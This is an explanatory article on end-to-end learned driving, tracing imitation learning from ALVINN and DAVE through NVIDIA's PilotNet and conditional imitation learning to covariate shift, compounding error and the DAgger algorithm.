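# End-to-end learned driving and its limits: imitation, rare hazards and synthesised training data

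## Background: how a car can learn to drive by copying people

In end-to-end learned driving, engineers train a neural network on recordings of human drivers instead of writing rules for what the car should do. The network receives data from the car's sensors and produces a steering command or a path to follow. A closely related approach uses a map-like drawing of the scene instead of raw camera images. Both the idea and the main worry about it date from the late 1980s. Recordings of good driving contain few mistakes and few emergencies, so a system that only copies them learns little about how to handle either.

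### The conventional chain

Most self-driving companies instead built a chain of separate programs. An ordinary scene shows how the chain works. The ego vehicle (the car the system drives) is going down a residential street. A cyclist is riding ahead near the kerb, and a delivery van is parked a few metres beyond her.

Perception turns camera images, and on many cars laser scans, into a list of objects: one cyclist, 25 metres ahead, moving at 15 km/h; one stationary van; the edges of the lane. Prediction estimates what each object will do next. In this case, the cyclist will probably swing out to pass the van in three or four seconds. Planning then picks a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each position. A sensible trajectory slows the car and keeps it behind the cyclist until she has passed the van. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake, and keeps correcting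 as the car strays from it.

In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built a small version of such a chain, without the prediction step. A neural network sorted every pixel of the camera image into one of five classes, such as road, lane marking or moving object. A hand-written planner switched between five states: following the road, turning left, turning right, crossing an intersection and stopping for a hazard. It entered the hazard state whenever the estimated probability of an obstacle passed a fixed threshold. A standard feedback controller then steered the car along the planner's waypoints at a target speed of 20 km/h.

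A major advantage of this design is that people can inspect it. If the car brakes for no visible reason, an engineer can check whether perception reported an obstacle that was not there or the planner mishandled a real one. The disadvantage is that information gets lost between modules. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that later modules cannot recover what an earlier one left out, and that the uncertainty of a detection is often not passed on. If perception passes on only a box labelled "cyclist", the planner cannot use the cyclist's glance over her shoulder, as a human driver would. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a doctoral thesis, adds that errors cascade through the modules when uncertainty is lost, and that people must write the planning rules by hand.

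### Three ways to learn instead

The most radical alternative is a single network that takes a camera image and outputs a steering command. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a lane-keeping system of this kind, which the chipmaker NVIDIA tested on public roads. Training adjusts everything between the image and the command to get the command right, and no part of the network is specifically assigned to find cyclists, for example.

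Mid-to-mid learning is a more cautious approach. Engineers keep separate systems for perception and control, and the network learns only the step between them, from a processed view of the scene to a trajectory. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), from the self-driving company Waymo, is the standard example. Its network receives the cyclist as a shape on a top-down drawing. The drawing omits her glance over her shoulder, as the conventional chain does, but moving a shape on a drawing is far easier than faking a photograph, so new training situations are easier to create.

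Joint training keeps perception, prediction and planning as distinct modules but trains them together. An error in the final trajectory then changes the weights of both the planner and the perception module. Engineers can still check where the system has located a cyclist, for example. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this "modular end-to-end" and gives the research systems MP3, UniAD and DiffStack as examples.

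Xu and colleagues use "end-to-end" both for single networks that go from pixels to steering and for jointly trained modules, whereas *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) reserves the word for designs in which a single learned module replaces all the others. The broader sense is more useful. In that sense, a system is end-to-end if its builders train it as a whole, from raw sensor data to a driving command or trajectory, whatever modules it contains. Mid-to-mid systems don't meet this definition because their perception comes ready-made.

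### Copying as a training objective

Whichever design they choose, researchers call the learned function a policy: it turns what the car observes into a driving command or a planned path. A demonstration is a recorded stretch of expert driving, with what the car observed and what the driver did at each moment. Learning to act from demonstrations is imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as a pile of questions with known answers and fits the policy to them:

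$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\,a_i\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the observation at recorded moment $i$, $a_i$ is the expert's action, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures the difference between two actions. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average difference between the policy's action and the expert's over all $N$ recorded moments. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) defines $\ell$ as the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. If steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the driver steered 0.10 while the policy outputs 0.14, the steering part of the loss is 0.04², or 0.0016. The formula has no term for collisions or for leaving the road.

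Researchers can test the resulting policy in two ways. In an open-loop test, they show it recorded frames from a human's drive and score its response to each one, but its responses do not affect which frame comes next. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own steering moves the car and so determines the next image. One such run is called a rollout. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, points out that at 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive involves 1,200 decisions, each affecting later observations, so small errors can compound. A low error on recordings is therefore necessary for good driving but does not prove that the policy drives well.

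Closed-loop tests on real streets are slow and expensive, and nobody can responsibly stage a child running in front of the car, so researchers also use simulators. CARLA, an open-source simulator released by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, began with two small towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road, and 18 combinations of light and weather. Researchers can train a policy in one town and test it in the other. CARLA renders camera images of streets with moving cars and pedestrians, and the policy's commands move the ego vehicle. It also supplies information that real streets don't, such as the exact position of every road user, a correct label for each pixel and a log of every collision and every drift onto the pavement. The simulator has since gained more towns, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard platform for developing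 and comparing driving systems.

### ALVINN: a van and a very small network

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described the first well-known network of this kind. The network steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse grid of laser distances. A single layer of 29 units connected these inputs to a row of 45 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van took the direction of the most active output unit.

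Pomerleau trained this first ALVINN on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes rather than on a person's driving. Each scene was paired with the curvature that would bring the van back to the road's centre. ALVINN then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. A hand-built image-processing program at the same university drove the course twice as fast, but programs of that kind had taken many months to develop and tune. ALVINN needed half an hour of training once the program that drew the scenes existed.

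Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a live human driver next, but he already saw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of returning to the centre after a mistake. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) described his solution. A person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles an hour while the network learned from the camera image and the current steering direction. Since the driver kept to the middle of the road, software shifted every image sideways in steps of 25 cm, seven to the left and seven to the right. This made 14 extra images for each one, showing the view from an off-centre van, and Pomerleau adjusted the steering direction for each to lead back to the centre.

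Training on a long straight stretch also made the network lose what it had learned about curves and drift towards always steering straight. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 varied scenes and replaced only some of them with each new image. With both fixes, ALVINN drove on dirt tracks, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. Developers have therefore used synthesised examples of recovery for nearly as long as they have trained cars to copy human drivers.

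### DAVE: 20 metres between crashes

DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle), funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, applied the idea to off-road driving in 2003 and 2004. It was a radio-controlled truck half a metre long with two cheap cameras. According to Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), a team of three to seven people completed the project in seven months with about $30,000 of hardware.

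In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues (2005) trained a network with about 72,000 adjustable weights to steer a truck by copying a human operator. The operator wore video goggles and drove the truck through parks, backyards and construction areas, going straight until an obstacle came close and then steering round it. These drives supplied 95,000 pairs of images for training. The network received images from only one moment at a time, because from successive frames it could have learned to estimate how sharply the truck was already turning and repeat that, which would have sent the truck round in circles.

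On recordings held back for testing, the network's choice among left, straight and right differed from the operator's in 35.8% of frames. LeCun and colleagues thought this figure misleadingly bad, since a truck can often pass a tree on either side. From a plot of 8,000 test frames, they judged that the network would have missed very few obstacles. Bojarski and colleagues, two of whom had worked on DAVE, later reported that it averaged about 20 metres between crashes when it drove the truck in complex environments, or about one crash every ten seconds at the truck's usual speed of 2 metres per second. DAVE was still promising enough to help justify a larger DARPA programme on learning for ground robots.

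### Telling the network where to turn

Neither vehicle could take directions. Pomerleau noted that at a fork ALVINN might favour both roads at once and swing back and forth between them. This happens because the training objective treats the expert's action as determined by the observation alone, but two drivers with the same view of a junction may turn different ways depending on where they are going. If half the recorded drivers steered −0.5 and half steered 0.5 from the same image, the output with the lowest average squared error is 0, which none of them chose.

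Codevilla and colleagues fixed this with conditional imitation learning. While recording, the driver pressed a button at each junction to indicate a left turn, a right turn or going straight, with "follow the road" as the default. The policy learned from triples of observation, command and action, so $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ in the objective becomes $\pi_\theta(o_i, c_i)$. When the learned policy drives, a passenger or a route planner supplies the command. In the version that worked best, the network has a separate final branch for each command, and the command selects which one controls the car. Feeding the command in as an extra input worked less well, probably because the network can ignore it.

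The policy learned from two hours of human driving in CARLA's first town and then attempted 50 trips in each town. It completed 88% of trips in the first town, compared with 20% for plain behaviour cloning, and 64% in the unfamiliar town, compared with roughly a quarter. The plain policy drove further between infractions in the first town, 5.76 km compared with 2.34 km, but it was free to take the easier road at every junction. When the policy was given an arrow to the destination instead, it completed only 24% of trips in the first town and tended to leave the road trying to cut straight across.

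The method also relied, again, on examples of recovery. For about 12 of the 120 minutes, a program pushed the steering off course while the human driver corrected it, and only the driver's corrections went into the training data. Without those minutes, the success rate fell from 88% to 56% in the first town and from 64% to 22% in the second. On a one-fifth-scale truck in a real residential area, the average number of human interventions per run rose from 0.67 to 8.67. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* describes how the company Wayve later used the method on full-size cars in complex city traffic, with a route map in place of the four commands.

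Dosovitskiy and colleagues had meanwhile compared their hand-built chain with conditional imitation trained on 14 hours of driving. On trips through traffic in the training town, the imitating policy reached its destination 83% of the time and the chain 77%. In the new town, the rates fell to 38% and 24%. The chain tended to work well or fail completely, depending on whether its perception module could find the road.

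The two systems differed more in the kinds of mistakes they made than in their totals. In traffic in the training town, the imitating policy drove 33.4 km between drifts onto the wrong side of the road, compared with 10.2 km for the chain, but it hit another car every 3.3 km, compared with every 16.4 km for the chain. It also hit pedestrians about three times as often. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed this to the training data, in which the driver hardly ever had to brake or swerve for a pedestrian.

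## The 2016 NVIDIA lane-keeping network

Despite DAVE's frequent crashes, two of its builders, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, thought the idea could work on full-size cars. They joined NVIDIA in February 2015 to find out. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recall how unsure the team was at the start, including about whether video of the road, paired only with a person's steering, contains enough information to learn from.

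The result was the lane-keeping system DAVE-2, later known as PilotNet, which steered from one camera image at a time.

### Recording the demonstrations

The recording car had three cameras behind the windscreen, on the left, centre and right. A computer stored their video together with the driver's steering, which it read from the car's internal data network. The trained network drives using only the centre camera. The other two supplied extra training images.

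Bojarski and colleagues expressed steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, with left turns negative and right turns positive. This makes the label independent of the car's geometry, so a right-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres has the label 0.005 in any car.

The turning radius r would have been a bad training target because it grows without limit as the road straightens. A car curving very slightly to the left might have r = −10,000, and a moment later, curving just as slightly to the right, r = 10,000. Under a squared-error loss, errors from such jumps would dominate. The corresponding values of 1/r are −0.0001 and 0.0001, and 1/r is 0 when the car drives straight.

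By 28 March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving. Most of it came from central New Jersey, with some motorway driving from Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and New York. The recordings covered residential streets with parked cars, tunnels and unpaved roads, by day and night, in fog, snow and rain, and sometimes with a low sun glaring off the road. The team told drivers to stay attentive but otherwise drive as they usually did.

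The team left out much of its 72 hours of recordings when training the network. It had labelled the recordings by what the driver was doing, and it kept only the stretches in which the driver was staying in a lane. It sampled these at 10 frames per second, since a higher rate would mostly have added near-duplicates. At that rate, even the full 72 hours would have given only about 2.6 million frames. The team also raised the proportion of frames from curves, to avoid the bias towards driving straight that Pomerleau had encountered in ALVINN.

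### The network

The network has nine layers. The first normalises the image with arithmetic that training does not change. Five convolutional layers follow. Each slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a painted line on the left also responds to one on the right. The first three convolutional layers use 5 by 5 filters and move them two positions at a time, which shrinks the image. The last two use 3 by 3 filters and move them one position at a time. Three fully connected layers then turn the result into a single number, the proposed 1/r.

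The network has about 27 million connections but only about 250,000 adjustable parameters, because its filters reuse their weights. Bojarski and colleagues intended the convolutional layers to extract features of the road and the last three layers to act as a steering controller, but they note that end-to-end training does not cleanly divide the two jobs between the layers.

The team trained the network by behaviour cloning, with the squared error in 1/r as the loss. The label for an ordinary frame from the centre camera is the driver's steering, while software calculates the labels for the many artificial frames.

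### Making images of mistakes

To teach the network to recover from mistakes, Bojarski and colleagues used a more elaborate version of Pomerleau's shifted images. Pomerleau had also considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but he rejected the idea because somebody would have had to switch learning off during every swerve away from the centre and on again for the return, and because swerving in traffic is dangerous (Pomerleau, 1992, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*).

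The left and right cameras provide two real off-centre views. Software creates all other shifted views, and every view in which the car points away from the direction of the road, by transforming the image from the nearest camera.

A correct transformation would require the distance to everything in the picture, which the team did not have. It therefore assumed that everything below the horizon is on flat ground and everything above it is infinitely far away. Lower rows of pixels then show closer ground. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, moving it half a metre sideways shifts each row below the horizon by a third of its distance from the horizon, so a row 30 pixels below moves 10 pixels, a row 3 pixels below moves 1 pixel, and the sky does not move. Rotations are simpler because every pixel moves sideways by the same amount.

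The software shifts lane markings correctly but distorts anything that stands up from the road, such as cars, trees and buildings. The foot of a lamp post, for example, moves by the correct amount, but its middle moves too little because the software treats those pixels as a more distant patch of road. The top doesn't move at all, so the post leans. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that these distortions posed no big problem for training, but they had to revise that judgement three years later.

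The NVIDIA team drew the size of each shift and rotation at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers. The 2020 report gives 20 cm as human drivers' typical sideways deviation. If that also held for the 2016 drivers, the artificial shifts had a standard deviation of 40 cm, and about one in 80 exceeded a metre. Larger shifts would have given the network examples of worse mistakes but also distorted the images more.

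Each altered image also needs a new label: the steering that would bring the car back to its proper position and direction in two seconds. Bojarski and colleagues gave no formula for it, but Pomerleau's thesis has one that does a similar job. Suppose the car should reach a target point after travelling a distance $l$, and driving straight ahead would take it past that point at a sideways distance $d$. The arc that leads to the target has

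$$\frac{1}{r}=\frac{2d}{l^2+d^2}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a driver is going straight down the middle of a lane at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), so the recorded label is 0. Software shifts the image so that the car appears half a metre too far to the right. In two seconds the car travels 30 metres, so the target is 30 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the left. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 / (30² + 0.5²), or about 0.0011. Since left is negative, the new training example pairs the shifted image with the label −0.0011, a gentle left-hand curve with a radius of about 900 metres.

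If the altered image also shows the car pointing 2 degrees to the right, driving straight for 30 metres would carry it roughly another metre away from the target. The label becomes −0.0034, a radius of about 290 metres. On a bend, the correction is added to the driver's steering. For a right-hand bend labelled 0.005, the half-metre shift to the right changes the label to 0.0039.

A car that followed the 900-metre arc all the way would reach the middle of the lane pointing about 2 degrees to the left. But the network issues a new command 30 times a second, so the car covers only the first half metre of each arc, and the commands become gentler as it nears the centre.

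The rotated views were essential. Before the team had a car that a computer could steer, it tested an early network in a small wheeled robot on an off-road path near the office. The robot kept to the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The engineers suspected that the network could recover from a sideways shift but not from pointing in the wrong direction. After they added rotated images, the robot could follow the path.

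### The replay simulator and the autonomy score

Each new network first had to prove itself in a simulator that the team had built from recorded drives. Because human drivers don't always keep to the middle, people first marked the centre of the lane for every frame of the test videos. A simulated drive then runs as follows:

1. The simulator gives the network the first frame, adjusted for any distance between the recording car and the lane centre.
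2. The network returns a steering command.
3. A mathematical model of the car works out its new position and heading.
4. The simulator takes the next recorded frame, transforms it to show the view from that position, and gives it to the network.

This is a closed-loop test, so a small steering error can grow as it would on the road. But the steering changes only the simulated car's own position. Other vehicles move as they did in the recording.

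When the simulated car strays more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts an intervention and puts the car back in the middle. Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, enough for a person to take over, recentre the car and switch the system on again. They defined the share of time in which the network could drive as

$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{\text{interventions}\times 6\text{ s}}{\text{elapsed time}}\right)\times 100$$

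Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%. A score of 98% means that interventions take up 2% of the time, which at six seconds each is one every five minutes. The simulator's test routes amounted to about three hours and 100 miles of driving in Monmouth County, New Jersey, so a network scoring 98% on them would have needed 36 interventions, about one every 4.5 km. Even a score of 99.9% would mean an intervention every 100 minutes.

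The score also counts every failure equally, whether a wheel goes slightly over the line on an empty road or the car swerves towards a lorry.

### On the road

In early 2016 the team received a Lincoln saloon that a computer could steer. The team first tested the car on private roads around its offices, and the next day on a twisty, hilly and badly paved public road nearby. A safety driver was always ready to take over.

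On a typical drive from the office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. This figure is the measured fraction of time the system was steering, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, and was not calculated with the formula. The number of times the safety driver stepped in can't be worked out from it alone, but if each takeover lasted about six seconds, there would again be one every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane motorway, without any intervention.

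Ten miles is too short to show much about the network's reliability. According to the 2020 report, early versions averaged about 10 km between interventions in the centre lane of the same motorway. If failures came at random at that rate, about one ten-mile drive in five would need no intervention. The result was still a large improvement on DAVE's 20 metres, though a marked road is much easier to drive on than a building site.

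A public demonstration at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas in January 2017 showed how closely performance depended on the training data. The team had prepared the network on the course in rainy weather. The driving got worse when the sun came out, and the car failed to stay in its lane after the organisers changed the fences and banners around the track. The engineers recorded new data on the spot and retrained the network, and the car went on to carry hundreds of passengers. This quick repair was possible only because the team knew in advance exactly where the car would drive.

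### Which parts of the image steer the car

The network's only training signal was a steering value, so it was never given labels showing where the road was. "End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" (2016) provided a first look at what its early layers had learned. Their activations traced the outline of the road in an image of an unpaved road, but were mostly noise for an image of a forest with no road.

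Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues extended this work in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017). They averaged the activations within each convolutional layer into a single map. They then enlarged the top layer's map to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the original image. The regions that remain bright had strong activation in every layer.

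On streets with painted lines, the method highlighted the lane markings and the lower edges of other cars, but not a pedestrian crossing line that ran across the direction of travel. Where there were no markings, it highlighted the parked cars or grass at the edge of the road. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, was not in the training data.

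The highlighted regions might still have little influence on the steering, so the researchers shifted only those regions sideways, along with a 30-pixel margin around them. The steering changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the network steered by the same features people use to find the lane, but weaker evidence that it had learned anything about traffic. The highlighted cars were useful because they marked the edge of the drivable road, and nothing in the training signal connected a parked car with the chance of its door opening.

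### From a steering command to a trajectory

By 2020 the team had replaced most of the original system. PilotNet now output a path of 100 points, one metre apart, instead of a steering command, and an independent controller steered the car along it. The team made this change because the same steering command can lead to different paths depending on the car, the road surface and its sideways slope. A single command also doesn't indicate where the car will be a few seconds later, which makes the command hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector.

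The network produced seven such paths at once: one for staying in the lane, four for the two halves of a lane change in either direction, and two for going left or right where the road splits. A separate navigation system chose among them. PilotNet also estimated the lane's boundaries, including on roads without painted lines.

The training data had also grown. From 2017 NVIDIA sent out a fleet of recording cars in the United States, Japan and Europe, and training on millions of frames took about two weeks. Mislabelled examples did harm out of proportion to their number. The engineers eventually found that they made the predicted path jitter from one frame to the next, and removing them made it steadier.

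Low image resolution was another weakness. The earlier input was 209 by 65 pixels, at which the full moon would have been two pixels across, and the predicted path sometimes swerved just before a motorway exit. The team began to sample the distant road more finely than the near road. This required 70% more computation and increased the distance between failures in simulation by about half.

Bojarski and colleagues now measured progress by the average distance the car drove before a person had to take over to avoid danger. On motorways this had risen from about 10 km to about 500 km. On one trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, the car needed one motorway intervention in about 1,300 km. The system used one front-facing camera and no laser scanner, radar or map. But the measure excludes places where motorways split or merge, so the 500 km figure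 applies to the simplest part of motorway driving.

### A simulator score that stopped meaning anything

The distorted lamp posts became a serious problem in mid-2019. Scores in the simulator kept rising with more data and a better network, but the car became less stable on the road.

The engineers got a hint from recordings of lane changes that had been included in the simulator tests by mistake. Networks trained only to stay in their lane followed the human driver's lane changes perfectly, though nothing about the road could explain it. The cause was the simulator, which used the same image transformations as the training data, so the picture was undistorted only when the simulated car was exactly where the recording car had been. In training, the labels had always led back to the human driver's path, where there was no distortion, so the network had learned to steer in whatever direction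 removed the distortion. This scored well in the simulator but was useless on a real road, where no such distortion exists.

To measure the effect, the team recorded the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice, once with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right. A sound network should drive down the middle in both simulations. The team calculated a score:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L-\bar{y}}{h_L}+\frac{y_R-\bar{y}}{h_R}\right|\times 100\%$$

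Here $h_L$ and $h_R$ are the human driver's average distances from the lane centre in the two recordings, $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the network's, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of $y_L$ and $y_R$. Distances are positive to the left and negative to the right. If the driver was 1 metre off centre each time and the network moved half a metre off centre in the same direction, the score is 50%. A network that is unaffected by the distortion scores 0%, even if it always drives a little too far to one side.

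Networks trained to follow the human path often scored above 50%. To fix this, people marked the edges of the lane in the recordings, and the line midway between them replaced the human path as the training label. Because human drivers wander around that line, the undistorted view no longer coincided with the correct path. The score fell below 5%, and the car drove well on the road again.

Pomerleau had met a version of this problem nearly 30 years earlier. Shifting an image sideways leaves a blank strip at one edge, and his first method of filling the strip smeared the road markings across it. The length of the smear correlated so closely with the correct steering that the network relied on it, then drove poorly once the smears were gone. When he filled the strip along the direction of the road instead, the steering error on 100 real test images fell by 37%.

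More accurate geometry does not remove the danger either. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes how comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems, shifts its camera views using an estimated distance for every pixel instead of assuming flat ground. The company typically has to keep the shifts under 4 metres to limit the distortions, which its driving policies still learned to exploit.

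### What the task left out

Lane keeping is only a small part of driving. The 2016 network did not control speed, so the team used the Lincoln's adaptive cruise control, a standard feature that adjusts speed to the car ahead. The network also had no route and could not start a turn, so the safety driver had to take over at intersections.

The task also excluded decisions about other road users. The network output only a curvature, and the team had kept only recordings in which the driver was staying in a lane. On the residential street with the cyclist and the parked van, the cruise control or the safety driver would have had to make the car wait behind her.

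Some of these gaps remain in products on the road today. *Lao Siji* (2026) starts from a driving model in the driver-assistance system openpilot that still accepts no route, and adds a component to supply one. NVIDIA has since gone much further with the model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which takes images from several cameras and plans the next six seconds of driving, including acceleration as well as curvature. According to NVIDIA, the released version, Alpamayo 1, has about 10 billion parameters, some 40,000 times as many as the 2016 network. NVIDIA developed the model because systems trained by imitation remain brittle in rare and dangerous situations, even with far more data and larger networks.

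## Why small errors grow when the copy drives

ALVINN, the NVIDIA network and conditional imitation learning all needed examples of a car returning to its lane. Without such examples, a policy that copies its expert almost perfectly can still drive badly, because each small error changes what it observes next. Since 2010, theorists have worked out how fast these errors can grow and what keeps them small.

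### Ten centimetres at a time

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives in the centre of a lane 3.6 metres wide, with 90 cm to spare on each side. Its policy has learned from recordings of human drivers whose position in the lane follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 cm. A slight steering error leaves the car 10 cm right of centre. The recordings contain many frames from that position, so the policy will usually steer back.

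But sometimes it makes more errors first. About 16% of the recorded frames come from 20 cm or more to the right of centre, one in 44 from 40 cm or more, and one in 740 from 60 cm or more. Only about one in 300,000 come from 90 cm or more, where the wheels reach the line. The policy has fewer examples to learn from the further the car drifts, so its errors tend to get larger as the car nears the line. Some of those examples are also misleading, since a driver who is 60 cm off centre may be starting a lane change.

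Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it drives. Compounding error is the growth of small mistakes that results from this shift. Most supervised learning doesn't have this problem. An image classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog still gets the same next picture.

In symbols, let $d_{\pi^*}$ be the distribution of situations that the expert $\pi^*$ meets and $d_\pi$ the distribution that the policy $\pi$ meets. Behaviour cloning minimises the first of these two averages, but the quality of the driving depends on the second:

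$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

Engineers can't calculate $d_\pi$ in advance unless they know exactly how the world responds to the car. Otherwise, they can only sample it by letting the policy drive.

### How much a rare mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound the harm these errors can do. Suppose a drive consists of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 (all is well) and 1 (something is badly wrong). Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a drive under policy $\pi$. In situations the expert encounters, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per decision.

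The limit follows from a short argument. Start the policy and the expert in the same place. As long as the policy has matched every one of the expert's actions, it is still in the expert's situations, where its error rate is $\varepsilon$. The chance that it makes at least one mistake in $T$ decisions is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. A drive without a mistake costs the same as the expert's. A drive with a mistake could, at worst, go wrong at every decision, which adds at most $T$. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its greatest possible cost gives

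$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T\varepsilon\times T=J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has $T = 600$ decisions. At an error rate $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000, $T\varepsilon$ is 0.06, so about six drives in a hundred contain a mistake. If the mistakes stayed independent, each would spoil a single decision, and the average drive would contain 0.06 bad decisions. If each mistake spoiled the whole drive, the average would be 36 bad decisions, or 3.6 seconds of bad driving. A drive ten times as long would multiply the first average by 10 and the second by 100.

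The figure of 36 is a worst case in which every mistake comes at the very start of the drive and the car never recovers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly milder calculation. If the policy is equally likely to err at every step and never recovers, the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and makes the remaining $T-t+1$ decisions wrong. Adding this up over the minute gives about 18, half the worst case, but the total still grows with the square of the drive's length as long as mistakes are rare.

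The harm a mistake does depends on whether the car can recover. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) measure this with $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert never needs more than two seconds to put things right, $u$ is 20 in the example, and the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, or 1.2. But this better bound holds only if $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the situations its own driving leads to, and behaviour cloning provides no guarantee about that rate.

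### DAgger: labelling the policy's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell therefore proposed to collect training data in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The current policy drives. In early rounds the expert may make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in hopeless situations.
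3. For every situation that came up, the expert states the action they would have taken.
4. These new examples join all the earlier ones.
5. A new policy learns from the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, the engineers keep the policy that performed best in validation.

If the first policy drifts 60 cm right of centre, the second round adds frames from that position, labelled with a turn to the left.

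Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and chose a steering value five times a second. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and showed little of how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples in each round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

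Covariate shift was especially clear in the game Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle, because no demonstration included that position. DAgger fixed this because later rounds contained many examples of Mario being stuck.

The theoretical guarantee concerns the best policy $\hat\pi$ among those that the rounds produce:

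$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss any single policy could have achieved on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. When $u$ is small, the cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive rather than its square.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The expert must be able to label any situation, and some policy of the chosen type must be able to imitate those labels well, or $\varepsilon_N$ will be large. The loss must be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. This holds for the kart's linear policy but generally not for a neural network. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, even with unlimited data in each round. For a lap of 1,000 decisions, this would mean at least on the order of a thousand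 rounds, whereas the kart needed only 15.

DAgger is awkward to use with a real car. The policy has to make its mistakes on the road, and the first policies make the most. A human who isn't controlling the car also has to supply 600 correct steering values for every minute of driving. People steer by feeling and seeing how the car responds, so someone turning a disconnected wheel is likely to turn it too far or too late. A safety driver who takes over provides natural corrections, but the car is then no longer where the policy would have taken it. Developers now use DAgger mainly in simulation, where crashes are harmless and a program can supply the labels. Ross and colleagues already did this for Mario, using a planning program with full access to the game's internal state as the expert.

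### When the square is unavoidable

Ross and Bagnell illustrated the quadratic growth with a policy that errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ and accumulates a loss of $T^2\varepsilon$. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would make no mistakes in that example after seeing a single demonstration. So the example left open whether a better method could always avoid quadratic growth.

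Rajaraman and colleagues studied worlds with a finite number of situations, $|S|$. If a learner clones $N$ demonstrations of drives of length $T$, it falls short of the demonstrator by an expected amount of order $|S|T^2/N$. They proved that no other method can guarantee a smaller shortfall in every such world, apart from constant factors. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the shortfall, but doubling the length of each drive quadruples it.

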